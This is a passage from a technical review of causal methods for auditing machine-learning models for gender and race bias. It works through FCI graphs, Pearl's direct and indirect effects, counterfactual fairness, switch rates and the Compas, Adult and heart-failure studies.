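| Most stable possible causes | Wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration, effusion |

To see how stable the edges were, they drew new samples from their data, ran FCI on each, and counted how often it identified a feature as a cause or possible cause of the prediction. They call the result a rough measure of confidence. An edge can appear in every sample and still be wrong, because a feature omitted from the data would be missing from all of them.

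Neither experiment has a known true graph, so the evidence for the results is that they make sense. Wing shape does distinguish birds, and the three lung findings do matter in pneumonia. That is weak support for an auditing method, since auditors are often looking for influences that don't make sense. Another problem is that the 120 comparison X-rays came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so every image with any of the seven findings was a pneumonia image. The three stable features may simply have been the ones common enough among 120 pneumonia patients for a test to detect.

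None of the three experiments tested a protected attribute. For skin colour, Sani and colleagues describe an informal check of Google's image-labelling service, which had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular".

### A test with gender, age and race

Cheong, Kalkan and Gunes, in *Causal Structure Learning of Bias for Fair Affect Recognition*, did include protected attributes. They trained ResNet-18 to recognise seven facial expressions, such as happy, angry and neutral, using 11,512 photographs from the web, and kept 2,876 for testing. Annotators had labelled each photograph by expression, gender, race and age group. They then ran FCI on those four labels and the network's predictions.

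Without background knowledge, FCI drew a definite, direct arrow from the expression label to the prediction and another from age to the expression label. It also found that gender shared one hidden common cause with the expression label and another with age. A second run added background knowledge that ruled out the expression label as a cause of any attribute and ruled out links between the attributes. In the resulting graph, gender and age were possible causes of the expression label, race had no edges, and the arrow from the expression label to the prediction remained. Gender had no edge to the prediction in either graph.

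Cheong and colleagues find it reassuring that only the label seems to cause the predictions directly. But the network classifies each test photograph from the face, as the annotator did, without access to the annotator's label. The paper's own diagram of the experiment has no direct link between label and prediction, and correcting a test photograph's label would not change the prediction. An arrow from label to prediction makes sense only if the label stands in for the expression itself.

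This matters for gender because the label is itself related to gender. Women appeared in 56.3% of the photographs, but in 62.4% of those labelled happy and only 27.4% of those labelled angry. Cheong and colleagues suggest that the mix of photographs or the annotators' judgements could explain this, and cite evidence that observers tend to see women's faces as happier than men's. If the annotators did so here, a network trained on their labels would learn the same bias. The missing edge between gender and prediction means only that FCI detected no further difference in the predictions for men and women whose faces had the same label.

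The graph gives race no edges, which is probably a mistake. Expression labels vary by race in Cheong and colleagues' own breakdown, although they saw no disparity like the one across gender. Asian faces made up 15.5% of the photographs, but only 7.1% of those labelled surprised and 6.1% of those labelled angry. If the breakdown describes the 2,876 test photographs, as the rounding suggests, a chi-square test of independence between race and expression gives a statistic of about 46, above the threshold of 26 for significance at the 1% level.

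The ban on links between attributes is also questionable. Age doesn't cause gender, but the two can be associated in photographs from the web, where women may on average be younger than men. FCI had found such an association before the ban. Forbidding an arrow between two attributes is reasonable, but assuming that they are independent in a particular dataset requires evidence.

Later studies have used FCI with protected attributes, but they don't establish how well it detects gender's influence on a model. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* (2026) examines a protected attribute's effect on an outcome in heart-failure data, not on a prediction. *See Me, Believe Me* (2024) looks for combinations of patthe patients' characteristics that lead to unjust terms about them, and finds that both the edges and their directions change as α increases from 0.01 to 0.05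 and 0.1. For the Compas data, *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) starts from FCI's equivalence class and reduces it to a single graph using domain knowledge, such as the assumption that there are no edges between age, sex and race. The reliability of its later analysis depends on those assumptions.

### When one column determines another

Sani and colleagues assume that no listed feature exactly determines another, because independence tests need variation in the features they test. Suppose the auditor lists both gender and the applicant's title, Mr or Ms, and the screener marks down everyone called Ms. Among applicants with the same title, gender doesn't vary, so it can't be associated with the score, and the algorithm deletes the edge between gender and score. It also deletes the edge between title and score, because title doesn't vary among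 applicants of the same gender. Nothing in the graph then leads to the score, even though the screener penalises women. If the auditor dropped either gender or title from the list, the graph would keep an edge between the remaining one and the score.

The prediction can cause similar trouble, because it is an exact function of the model's input. Suppose a screener gives exactly three points per year of experience, and women have less experience on average. The true graph is gender → experience → score. Holding experience fixed makes gender and score independent, so the algorithm rightly deletes the edge between them. But applicants with the same score also have the same experience, so holding the score fixed makes gender and experience independent, and the algorithm deletes that edge too. Gender is left with no edges, and the graph wrongly shows it as unrelated to the score.

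Forbidding the arrow from score to experience doesn't help if the algorithm applies the ban only after deleting edges. The algorithm can avoid the problem by never holding the prediction fixed when it tests whether two features are independent. The prediction causes neither feature, so holding it fixed is never necessary to separate them.

Exact dependence is mostly not a problem for image models, because two birds with the same 26 attributes still differ in pose, lighting and background, so the network's predictions can vary between them. It is a bigger problem for models that read a small table, such as a credit model with ten columns. If the auditor includes all ten in the graph, there can be no hidden common cause of an input and the prediction, but the prediction becomes an exact function of the columns. Leaving some out gives the tests variation to work with, but then there can be hidden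 common causes again. An auditor who knows all the inputs and can run the model would do better to change the inputs directly and use a learned graph only for how gender affects them.

### Checking the graph against the model's known inputs

An auditor often knows whether a model receives gender as an input, and can use this to check the graph. Under a strict definition based only on inputs, from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), a decision is biased if changing only protected features would change it, and a classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is. A model that never receives gender always passes this test for gender, even if it relies on proxies. The paper's examples of protected features include zip codes, so an auditor can extend the definition to proxies, but only to those already identified.

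If gender isn't an input, the model computes its prediction from the inputs X alone, and for a protected attribute A

P(Ŷ | X, A) = P(Ŷ | X).

Two applicants with identical inputs get the same score whatever their gender. (If the model has a random element, they get the same distribution of scores.) A feature list that captured everything in X would therefore leave no direct edge from gender to Ŷ. If FCI nevertheless draws one, there are three possible explanations:

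- The list lacks a feature. For example, the auditor lists the level of each applicant's degree, but the model also marks down the name of a women's college.
- The list contains the right feature but measures it badly. The auditor's software might count part-time years as full years while the model does not, and more women than men work part-time.
- An independence test gave the wrong answer.

In the first two cases the predictions depend on gender only indirectly, and the edge is a reason to look for a proxy. If adding the name of the college removes the edge, the college is probably the proxy. If the edge disappears when the auditor repeats the analysis with new applicants, it may have been a test error.

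Conversely, if the model does receive gender and gives it a substantial weight, the graph should include an edge from gender to Ŷ. An auditor who doesn't know the weight can train two practice models on the same records, one that gives gender a known weight and one that ignores it, and check whether the procedure finds the edge only for the first.

The auditor needs to know how the practice models work as well as how the data arose. Khademi and Honavar, who estimate the causal effect of each input without learning a graph, tested their approach on a neural network trained with 12 features, only three of which determined the true class. They report that all six of their estimators found effects for those three features alone. Yet four of the six gave a p-value of 0.04 for the twelfth feature, below their threshold of 0.05. This may have been a false alarm, since nine independent tests of irrelevant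 features at that threshold produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. Or the network may have learned a slight dependence on the twelfth feature, because networks can pick up patterns unrelated to the true class. The logistic regression in the shape simulation avoids this ambiguity because the auditor can read its coefficients.

### Feature importance and causal attribution

Auditors more often explain a model with feature-importance scores, which rate how much each feature contributes to a prediction. *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models* (Gao and Zhao, 2025) argues that most explanation tools measure association rather than causation, and uses two paradoxical examples to show that such explanations are generally inadequate. In the shape simulation, the triangle would get a high importance score if the score were based on association, although adding or removing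 a triangle wouldn't change the classifier's output.

Omitted features can also hide an effect. Shapley values, a popular kind of importance score borrowed from game theory, average the change in the expected prediction as a feature joins every possible combination of the others. Sani and colleagues examine a version that already adjusts for recorded confounders. In hiring terms, suppose part of a score is μ₀ × experience × references, and take an applicant with exactly average experience. The correct Shapley value of experience for this applicant is

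−½ × μ₀ × Cov(experience, references).

With μ₀ = 1 and a covariance of 4, that is −2. If the auditor leaves references off the list, the calculation gives 0, so experience appears to have had no effect.

They also ran two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, on the bird and X-ray networks. Both tools highlight the parts of an image that contribute to a prediction. But wing shape and wing pattern occupy the same part of a photograph, so the user can't tell from a highlighted wing which one matters. A highlighted first name on a résumé would also be ambiguous, because a name can signal gender, ethnicity and age. The comparison isn't quite fair, since FCI had human annotations and the other tools had only pixels. LIME and SHAP can also explain single decisions, which is what a rejected applicant would want, and show how much each feature contributes. FCI's edges describe a whole population and have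 no size.

Khademi and Honavar's causal attribution does estimate the size of each input's effect on the model's output. For each input, they weight the cases so that it is no longer associated with the other inputs, then estimate how the output changes as that input changes. They do this with six estimators and advise trusting the results on which the estimators largely agree. All six rely on there being no hidden confounders, so their agreement isn't evidence that there are none.

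One of their experiments used a neural network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from a patient's age, gender and 16 voice measurements. According to all six estimators, being a woman lowered the predicted score, with estimates ranging from −1.48 to −2.37. For a voice measurement called Jitter:RAP, the estimates ranged from about −4,800 to +23,800, with significant results both above and below zero. The estimates probably vary this much because of another exact relationship. Apart from rounding, a second input, Jitter:DDP, is three times Jitter:RAP, so one never changes in the data without the other.

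The estimate for gender measures only the effect of the gender entry in the model's input. The weighting balances the voice measurements between men and women, which removes any influence that gender has on the prediction through the voice. An auditor who can run the network could find the remaining effect without any of the six estimators, by switching the entry from male to female and comparing the two predictions.

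## Measuring how much of a prediction is due to gender

Switching the gender entry in a model's input shows only how that entry directly affects the prediction. If gender also affects experience, and the model uses experience, an auditor needs to measure both the direct effect and the effect through experience, and to separate the two.

Suppose a screener gives each applicant a positive or negative prediction based on gender, experience, and other parts of the résumé that are unrelated to either.

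| | Share with high experience | Chance of a positive prediction, low experience | Chance, high experience | Chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 40% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Men | 60% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.48 |

The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32 for women and 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48 for men, so the gap is 0.16.

### Direct and indirect effects

Write Ŷ(man) for the prediction that an applicant would get if gender were "man" and everything that gender affects changed accordingly. The total effect of gender is

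TE = P(Ŷ(man) = 1) − P(Ŷ(woman) = 1),

where 1 stands for a positive prediction. In this example gender affects experience and has no common cause with the prediction. Intervening on gender therefore gives the same chances as observing it, and the total effect is the whole gap, 0.16.

To split this effect, the auditor has to imagine an applicant whom the screener treats as a man but who has the experience she would have had as a woman, or the reverse. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, gave formulas for both cases. Let M stand for the mediators (here, experience) and M(woman) for the values they would take if the applicant were a woman. The natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect are

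NDE = P(Ŷ(man, M(woman)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(woman) = 1)

NIE = P(Ŷ(woman, M(man)) = 1) − P(Ŷ(woman) = 1).

When there are no confounders, an auditor can compute both from ordinary records:

NDE = Σₘ [P(Ŷ = 1 | man, m) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, m)] × P(m | woman)

NIE = Σₘ P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, m) × [P(m | man) − P(m | woman)].

If the screener treated women as it treats men but women's experience stayed the same, their chance would be 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42. That is 0.10 above their actual chance of 0.32, so the direct effect is 0.10. If women had men's experience but the screener treated them as it does now, their chance would be 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.38. That is 0.06 above their actual chance, so the indirect effect is 0.06.

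Pearl connects the direct effect to a 1996 US court ruling, which held that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee's race or sex been different and everything else the same. The indirect effect can be used to forecast the preference that would remain if employers had no way of learning an applicant's gender. In the example, a developer who hid gender from the screener and changed nothing else would cut the gap from 0.16 to 0.06. Retraining the screener could widen the gap again if the new version relied on a proxy for gender.

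The two effects add up to 0.16 only because being a man adds 0.10 to the chance at both levels of experience. Suppose the screener rewards experience more in men, so that a man with high experience has a chance of 0.7. The total effect is then 0.22, while the direct effect is 0.14 and the indirect effect is still 0.06. The remaining 0.02 arises because men both have more experience and get more credit for it.

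Pearl proves that the total effect equals the direct effect in one direction minus the indirect effect in the opposite direction. The direct effect from woman to man is 0.14 and the indirect effect from man to woman is −0.08, so the total effect is 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22. An auditor could equally well subtract the direct effect from man to woman, −0.16, from the indirect effect from woman to man, 0.06, and also get 0.22. The direct share of the gap is thus 64% or 73%, depending on the direction in which the direct effect is measured. Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction*, which presents a Python package for such audits, averages the two directions, giving 0.15 direct and 0.07 indirect in this example.

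The direct effect also depends on the weight given to each experience level. With this interaction, being a man adds 0.10 to the prediction at low experience and 0.20 at high experience. Pearl's direct effect averages the two, weighting each by the share of women at that level. Binkytė and colleagues define the direct effect as Pearl does, but their formula uses the shares among all applicants, so it doesn't match their definition when experience is a mediator. With equal numbers of men and women, it gives 0.15 instead of 0.14.

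Natural effects also require an assumption that no experiment can check, because nobody can observe the same applicant as both a woman and a man. The assumption is that the prediction an applicant would get at a given gender and experience is unrelated to the experience the applicant would have had as the other gender. Under weaker assumptions, according to *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025), the data determine only upper and lower bounds on these effects. The assumption is easier to defend for a model than for a human manager, because if the auditor has listed every input, the inputs fix the prediction, and it can't also vary with unobserved experience.

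### Confounders and spurious association

A discovery algorithm may reverse the arrow between gender and experience if the auditor hasn't forbidden it. The numbers in the table stay the same, but experience becomes a confounder, and setting an applicant's gender no longer changes their experience.

With equal numbers of men and women, half of all applicants have high experience. The average chance across all applicants would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45 if all were men and 0.35 if all were women. The total effect is the difference, 0.10. The other 0.06 of the gap is spurious association, which arises because men in the data have more experience for reasons other than their gender.

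| | Experience as mediator | Experience as confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between men and women | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Total effect | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Direct effect | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Indirect effect | 0.06 | 0 |
| Spurious association | 0 | 0.06 |

The general formula for the total effect with confounders Z is

TE = Σ_z [P(Ŷ = 1 | man, z) − P(Ŷ = 1 | woman, z)] × P(z),

and the spurious association is the gap minus this total effect.

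An auditor therefore has to decide which variables are mediators and which are confounders. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, offer a template for this, the standard fairness model. It's a causal graph with four groups of variables:

- the protected attribute A
- the confounders Z, which A does not affect
- the mediators, which A may affect
- the outcome, or in an audit of a model, the prediction.

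The attribute and the confounders can each affect the mediators and the prediction, and the mediators can affect the prediction. A double-headed arrow joins the attribute to the confounders, which means they can be correlated without either causing the other. If gender is the attribute, age could be a confounder when a firm's older applicants are mostly men. In the Compas data, with race as the attribute, Plečko and Bareinboim treat gender and age as confounders, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators.

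The template saves work because the auditor doesn't need to know the arrows within a group. But the auditor has to assume that there are no hidden common causes between groups, except those the double-headed arrow allows.

Mahajan used this template on a logistic regression that predicts from the Adult data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's average predicted chance was 0.203 lower for women than for men. Of this gap, 0.165 (about four fifths) was direct, 0.039 went through mediators such as education and occupation, and none was spurious (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding). But a regression can give gender a large weight because gender stands in for something the model lacks, so a developer can't tell from these figures why the model learned to use gender.

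Splitting the indirect effect among several mediators is harder because the result can depend on the order in which they are changed. Suppose a screener accepts only applicants with both a degree and a certificate, and that men have both while women have neither. If a woman is given the degree first, she is accepted only once the certificate is added, so the certificate appears responsible for the whole effect. If she is given the certificate first, the degree appears responsible instead. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) splits the effect by following the order of the mediators in the graph. The choice among possible orders makes no difference in a linear model whose mediators are independent of each other given gender and the confounders.

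An average direct effect of zero doesn't prove that a screener ignores gender. In an example by Plečko and Bareinboim, a start-up's hiring favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by 20 points among older ones. Half of the applicants are young, so the average direct effect is zero. The overall gap between men and women is also zero. Plečko and Bareinboim also define effects for narrower groups. Women in this example are more often young than old, so the direct effect among women alone is about 3.5 percentage points. Splitting the applicants by age as well shows the full 20-point effect in each age group.

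### Counterfactual fairness

Averages over a group don't tell a rejected applicant whether gender made a difference in her case. Counterfactual fairness, as Kusner and colleagues define it, applies to each person. For someone with attribute a and other features x, a prediction is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ of the attribute. Both sides concern the same person, and only the attribute and its consequences change. This is different from comparing a woman with a man who has equal experience, because the woman might have had more experience as a man.

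A model can satisfy this condition by using only features that the attribute doesn't affect. If gender affects experience, a model that uses experience will generally violate the condition, even if gender isn't an input. A perfectly accurate prediction of loan defaults would also violate it if the protected attribute affected who defaults. An auditor who considers experience a legitimate criterion would need a path-specific version, which allows gender to affect the prediction only through experience.

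Computing a counterfactual takes more than a graph, because the auditor needs an equation for each variable that the attribute affects. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, illustrate the calculation with a tax authority that predicts fraud from income, a scenario inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and income I, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, follows

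I = 0.5 + 0.2 × N + U,

where U stands for everything else that affects a person's income. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, and the model gives him a fraud probability of 0.2. The auditor works out what his income would have been as an immigrant in three steps.

1. Abduction: use what is known about Bob to find his U. Since 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + U, it is 0.2.
2. Action: set N to 0, and leave U alone.
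3. Prediction: compute the new income, 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The auditor then runs the fraud model with an income of 0.7. If the fraud probability stays at 0.2, the model is counterfactually fair to Bob. If it rises, for example to 0.35, Bob's nationality affects the prediction even though it isn't one of the model's inputs. The result depends on the equation as well as the model. If the auditor had assumed that nationality adds 0.4 to income, Bob's U would have been 0 and his income as an immigrant 0.5.

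Bob's income determines his U exactly, but a person's records often fit several values of U. Kusner and colleagues then use a probability distribution over those values. In the hiring example, the share of women with high experience would rise from 40% to 60% if they had been men. If nobody would have less experience as a man than as a woman, 20 of every 100 women must have low experience but would have had high experience as men. These 20 are a third of the 60 women with low experience, so a woman with low experience, whose chance is 0.2, would have had a chance of ⅓ × 0.6 + ⅔ × 0.3 = 0.4 as a man. The chance for a woman with high experience would have risen from 0.5 to 0.6.

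The average of these changes over all women is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16, which is the total effect. For the same model and graph, the average individual change must equal the total effect, so comparing the two is a useful check on software. Mahajan reports that a model predicting law students' grades gave white students an average of 0.978 more than Black students. The graph had no confounders, so switching a Black student's race should also raise the predicted grade by 0.978 on average. But the package's individual-level measure was 0.001, and Mahajan concluded that the model was counterfactually fair and that fairness can differ between individuals and groups. Fairness can differ in that way, but this doesn't explain the discrepancy, which must come from how the package computed one or both figures.

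### Switch rates

For yes-or-no decisions, an auditor can count how many would have gone the other way. Pinto, Carreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The Matrix Reloaded*, define two rates:

- The positive switch rate is the share of negative decisions that become positive when a case is replaced by its counterfactual.
- The negative switch rate is the share of positive decisions that become negative.

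They also define an overall switch rate, the share of all decisions that reverse. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness* (2026) uses the same measure and calls it "counterfactual disparity".

If we treat the four chances in the hiring table as scores, and the employer shortlists everyone who scores at least 0.4, then every applicant with high experience is shortlisted and nobody else is. The employer rejects 60 of every 100 women, and 20 of those 60 would have had high experience as men, so the positive switch rate for women is 20/60, or 33%. The employer shortlists 60 of every 100 men, and 20 of those 60 would have had low experience as women, so the negative switch rate for men is also 33%. No decisions switch in the other direction.

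If the auditor pooled men and women, the positive and negative switch rates would both be 20%, and the screener would seem to favour neither group. Pinto and colleagues therefore recommend computing the rates separately for each group. A high positive switch rate for women suggests a bias against them, and a high negative switch rate suggests a bias in their favour.

The rates also depend on how the auditor builds the counterfactuals. With the same cut-off, changing only the gender entry would reverse no decisions, because every reversal comes from the change in experience. Pinto and colleagues don't require a causal graph. They adjust features correlated with gender, so that a woman with high testosterone for a woman becomes a man with high testosterone for a man. Valério and colleagues instead derive the counterfactuals from a causal graph. With Pinto and colleagues' method, a decision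 may reverse because of a feature that is only correlated with gender, and such a reversal doesn't show that gender caused the decision.

Switch rates don't count changes in score that don't cross the cut-off. If a group's scores fall from 90% to 55% in the counterfactual and the cut-off is 50%, no decision reverses. To detect such shifts, Pinto and colleagues also report the square root of the average squared change in score, which would be 35 percentage points here.

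### What "gender dominates" could mean

An auditor who reports that gender dominates a model's predictions could mean at least five different things, and the hiring example shows that some can be true while others are false.

| Meaning | Gender | Experience | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect on the chance of a positive prediction | 0.16 in total, 0.10 directly | 0.30 | Experience |
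| Largest share of the gap between men and women | 0.10 directly | 0.06 as mediator | Gender |
| Most variation explained | 23% | 91% | Experience |
| Most decisions reversed, cut-off 0.4 | 20% | 100% | Experience |
| Most decisions reversed, cut-off 0.25 | 60% | 50% | Gender |

Going from low to high experience raises anyone's chance by 0.30, almost twice the total effect of gender. But this comparison depends on the units. If the records gave experience in years and each year added 0.03, gender would have a larger effect than one year of experience but a smaller effect than ten years.

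The direct path from gender accounts for the largest share of the gap, 0.10 of the 0.16, or 62.5%. Experience has a larger effect on any one applicant, but it contributes less to the gap because men and women differ only moderately in experience. The percentage also doesn't show how large the gap is, because a gap of 0.0016 with 0.0010 of it direct would produce the same percentage.

One way to compare gender and experience is by how much of the variation in predictions each explains. With equal numbers of men and women, gender alone explains 23% of the variance in the four chances, and experience alone explains 91%. These add up to more than 100% because gender and experience are correlated. Gender's share also depends on the proportion of applicants who are women. If only one applicant in ten were a woman, it would drop to about 10%, even though the screener would treat every woman as before.

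The ranking of attributes by how many decisions they reverse depends on the cut-off. At 0.4, changing experience reverses every decision. At 0.25, the employer rejects only women with low experience, so changing experience reverses every woman's decision and no man's, or 50% overall. Changing gender and letting experience change with it reverses 60% of decisions in each group.

Sani and colleagues counted how often each edge appears in resampled data. This measure of an edge's stability favours features that vary a lot. Suppose five of 2,000 applicants have won a prize that raises their chance from 0.4 to 0.8. The edge from gender would appear in nearly every resample, but the edge from the prize would often be missing, even though the prize's effect is four times the direct effect of gender.

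Philosophers have faced the same difficulty in measuring causal strength in general. In *Foundations for a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, Sprenger (2016) argues that no single measure can satisfy all the natural constraints, and shows that two popular measures follow from different sets of plausible conditions.

For a fairness audit, the size of gender's effect along each path is more useful than its rank. A hiring screener can discriminate against women even if experience affects its predictions three times as much as gender does. Rank is useful for deciding which part of the gap to address first, and the natural measure is then each part's share of the gap.

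A small p-value does not establish any of the five meanings. The American Statistical Association's official position is that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). With half a million men and half a million women, positive prediction rates of 41% and 40% would give a p-value far below one in a billion. The gap in the hiring example is much larger, at 0.16, but with 25 men and 25 women it amounts to 12 positive predictions against 8, and the p-value is about 0.25.

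The statement also warns that running several analyses and reporting only those that pass a significance threshold makes the p-values almost impossible to interpret. Trying all five meanings and reporting only the one that ranks gender first would be a similar mistake, so an auditor should choose the meaning before seeing the results.

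## Why different learned graphs give different verdicts

Every effect in the hiring example depended on a graph the auditor took as given. When the graph is learned from data, two algorithms can return different graphs, and a single algorithm can leave the direction of some edges undetermined. Binkytė and colleagues measured how much this matters by running several algorithms on the Compas and Adult data and computing the effects of race and sex from each graph.

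### Compas: reversing one edge

The Compas analysis used five variables: race, sex, age, prior offences, and whether the defendant committed a violent offence within two years. Race, sex and age formed the first tier, prior offences the second and reoffending the third. Besides PC, FCI and GES, the analysis included SBCN, a method from discrimination research in which a cause must precede its effect and raise its probability. Where an algorithm left edges undirected, the analysis tried every combination of directions that created no new collider and reported the range of effects.

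The total effect of race was unfavorable to non-white defendants in every graph, but its size ranged from 0.050 to 0.125. The upper figure equals the whole gap in recorded reoffending between white and non-white defendants. Graphs in which race affects age and sex give this figure, because in them nothing confounds race and reoffending.

The indirect effect could even change sign between graphs. Binkytė and colleagues regarded prior offences as a legitimate explanation of a gap, but counted paths that run only through age or sex as discrimination. In the graph PC learned, race points to both age and sex, and those paths carried an effect of 0.096 against non-white defendants. Reversing the edge between race and age changed the effect to −0.064, an apparent advantage for non-white defendants. Both graphs belong to the same equivalence class, so independence tests cannot distinguish them.

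Neither direction makes literal sense, since race and age don't determine each other. The two are associated in these records because of who lives in Broward County and who ends up in its courts. Plečko and Bareinboim's template treats age and sex as confounders in these data. Under that assumption, the lowest total effect, 0.050, is the most credible, and race has no effect through age or sex. Only FCI's graph allowed this reading. In the PC and GES graphs, arrows from both age and sex into race would create a new collider, which the equivalence class rules out.

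The size of the reversal is also suspicious. Once age is treated as a confounder, the only discriminatory path left is race → sex → reoffending. The effect along this path is the difference in the share of men between the racial groups, multiplied by the difference in reoffending rates between men and women of the same race. To reach 0.064, both differences would have to be around 25 percentage points, which seems too large. Part of the change may therefore come from how the software estimated the effects.

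The algorithms also disagreed about whether race directly affects reoffending. PC and FCI drew that edge, while GES and SBCN didn't. Binkytė and colleagues attribute the missing edge to the threshold for accepting a causal relation. With 6,000 cases and continuous variables, PC at their α of 0.01 keeps an edge if the remaining correlation exceeds about 0.033, while GES with the usual BIC keeps it only if the correlation exceeds about 0.038. With categorical variables, the penalty in GES is often heavier because one edge can add several parameters. This kind of disagreement concerns a weak effect, but Binkytė and colleagues consider any direct effect discriminatory, so the choice of algorithm would determine whether an auditor reported direct discrimination.

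### Adult: is there a direct edge from sex to income?

The Adult data produced a similar spread of results. Binkytė and colleagues used 32,561 records and seven variables: age, sex, education, marital status, type of employer, weekly hours, and whether income exceeded $50,000. This time they treated age and marital status as discriminatory mediators and education as a legitimate one.

The undirected edge between age and sex again accounted for much of the difference. In GES's graph, the total effect of sex was 0.196 if sex affects age and 0.157 if age affects sex. In the graphs from PC and FCI, which had the same structure, the effect through discriminatory mediators ranged from −0.003 to 0.184.

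The part of the pay gap that education could explain depended on the algorithm. It reached 0.132 in the PC and FCI graphs, but in the GES graph it was either zero or −0.027, slightly in women's favour. An employer who blamed the gap on education could therefore cite the PC graph but not the GES one. The result also depends on Binkytė and colleagues' rule for mixed paths, which counts a path as legitimate if it contains at least one legitimate mediator. Under this rule, sex → education → marital status → income is legitimate even though it passes through marital status.

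Zanna and colleagues ran PC, GES and FCI on Adult three years later and got different direct edges.

| Study and edge | PC | GES | FCI | SBCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binkytė and colleagues, race → reoffending | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Binkytė and colleagues, sex → income | No | No | No | Yes |
| Zanna and colleagues, sex → income | Yes | Yes | Unresolved | Not run |

In the later study, PC also found indirect paths from sex to income through marital status, relationship (a person's role in the household), type of employer and hours worked. GES found no directed path from race to income. FCI found a fully directed path to income from marital status, but none from race, sex or age. Zanna and colleagues class the finding as assumption-sensitive or unresolved on a Causal Card, their form for documenting such claims.

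Zanna and colleagues included race, occupation and relationship, which the other study did not, but extra variables shouldn't create a direct edge between sex and income. If sex and income are independent among people with the same education and marital status, adding a column for occupation doesn't change that. With reliable tests, more columns can only give PC more ways to remove the edge.

The tiers don't readily explain the difference either. Binkytė and colleagues imposed tiers and Zanna and colleagues mention none, but in principle tiers don't remove edges.

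The remaining possible explanations are the tests, the scores and the coding of the data. Zanna and colleagues don't state a test or a threshold. With 32,561 people, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 would lower the weakest correlation that PC keeps from about 0.014 to 0.011, so the choice of threshold would matter only for an extremely weak edge. Coding could matter more. If an analyst numbers the categories of marital status from 1 to 7 and uses partial correlations, holding that number fixed removes only part of the influence of marital status. Sex and income may then remain associated, in which case PC will draw a direct edge between them, as it did when the analyst sorted experience into two bins. Neither paper gives enough detail to test this explanation.

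In these calculations, a missing edge sets the direct effect to exactly zero. In the audit of an Adult model described earlier, Mahajan used a template that always includes the direct arrow, and attributed about four fifths of the gap to it. That figure concerns the model's predictions rather than recorded incomes, so it doesn't contradict the 2023 graphs. But an auditor who keeps the arrow and estimates its size can find either a small effect or a large one, while letting an algorithm delete the arrow rules out finding a large one.

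### Heart failure: comparing a learned graph with an expert's

Neither study had an expert's graph to compare with the learned ones. *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms* has one for 299 patients with heart failure, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. With help from a clinical expert, the researchers drew a graph connecting 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables. They then tried to recover those connections from the data, ignoring their directions.

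| Algorithm | Expert's edges found, out of 27 | Edges not in the expert's graph |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 1 |
| LiNGAM | 10 | 3 |

With so few patients, the algorithms could hardly have found weak connections. At α = 0.05, the usual test for continuous variables misses most correlations below about 0.11 in a sample of this size.

The researchers then estimated gender's direct effect as −6.88% under the expert's graph and +3.17% under FCI's. The indirect effect was −4.48% under the expert's graph and +5.03% under FCI's. Neither direct effect was distinguishable from zero, and the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39 percentage points, so the sign changes aren't evidence that gender has opposite effects under the two graphs.

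The change in the mediators is easier to interpret. In FCI's graph, only ejection fraction (the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat) still mediated between gender and death. The analysis now counted every other variable's contribution as spurious association instead of as part of the indirect effect. If an algorithm misses an edge from gender to blood pressure, the graph loses a path, and the error can also lead the auditor to treat blood pressure as a confounder and adjust away differences that gender may have caused.

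The expert's graph may also be wrong. The researchers drew it from one expert's views and published research, after the data had been collected. It contains cycles, which the algorithms' assumptions exclude. The researchers also describe poor follow-up as a cause of death, but the follow-up variable records how long a patient was monitored, and monitoring ended when the patient died. An arrow from follow-up to death would therefore probably point the wrong way.

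All three studies analyse recorded outcomes (reoffending, income and death), so none of them shows that a model depends on race or gender. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) proposes estimating the protected attribute's total effect on both the original human decision and the algorithm's prediction. If being a man raised an applicant's chance of selection by 0.05 with the managers and by 0.16 with the screener, the screener would have widened the gap between men and women. Both estimates would still depend on the graph. An auditor can check whether a model receives gender as an input, but the edge between age and gender has to be inferred from the data, and it is just as ambiguous when a prediction replaces the recorded outcome.

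### Confidence intervals after learning a graph

In the heart-failure study, the standard deviations fell from over 39 percentage points under the expert's graph to less than 10 under FCI's. The smaller standard deviations don't make FCI's graph more trustworthy, because an analysis with one mediator has less to estimate and its error bars are calculated as if the graph were known.

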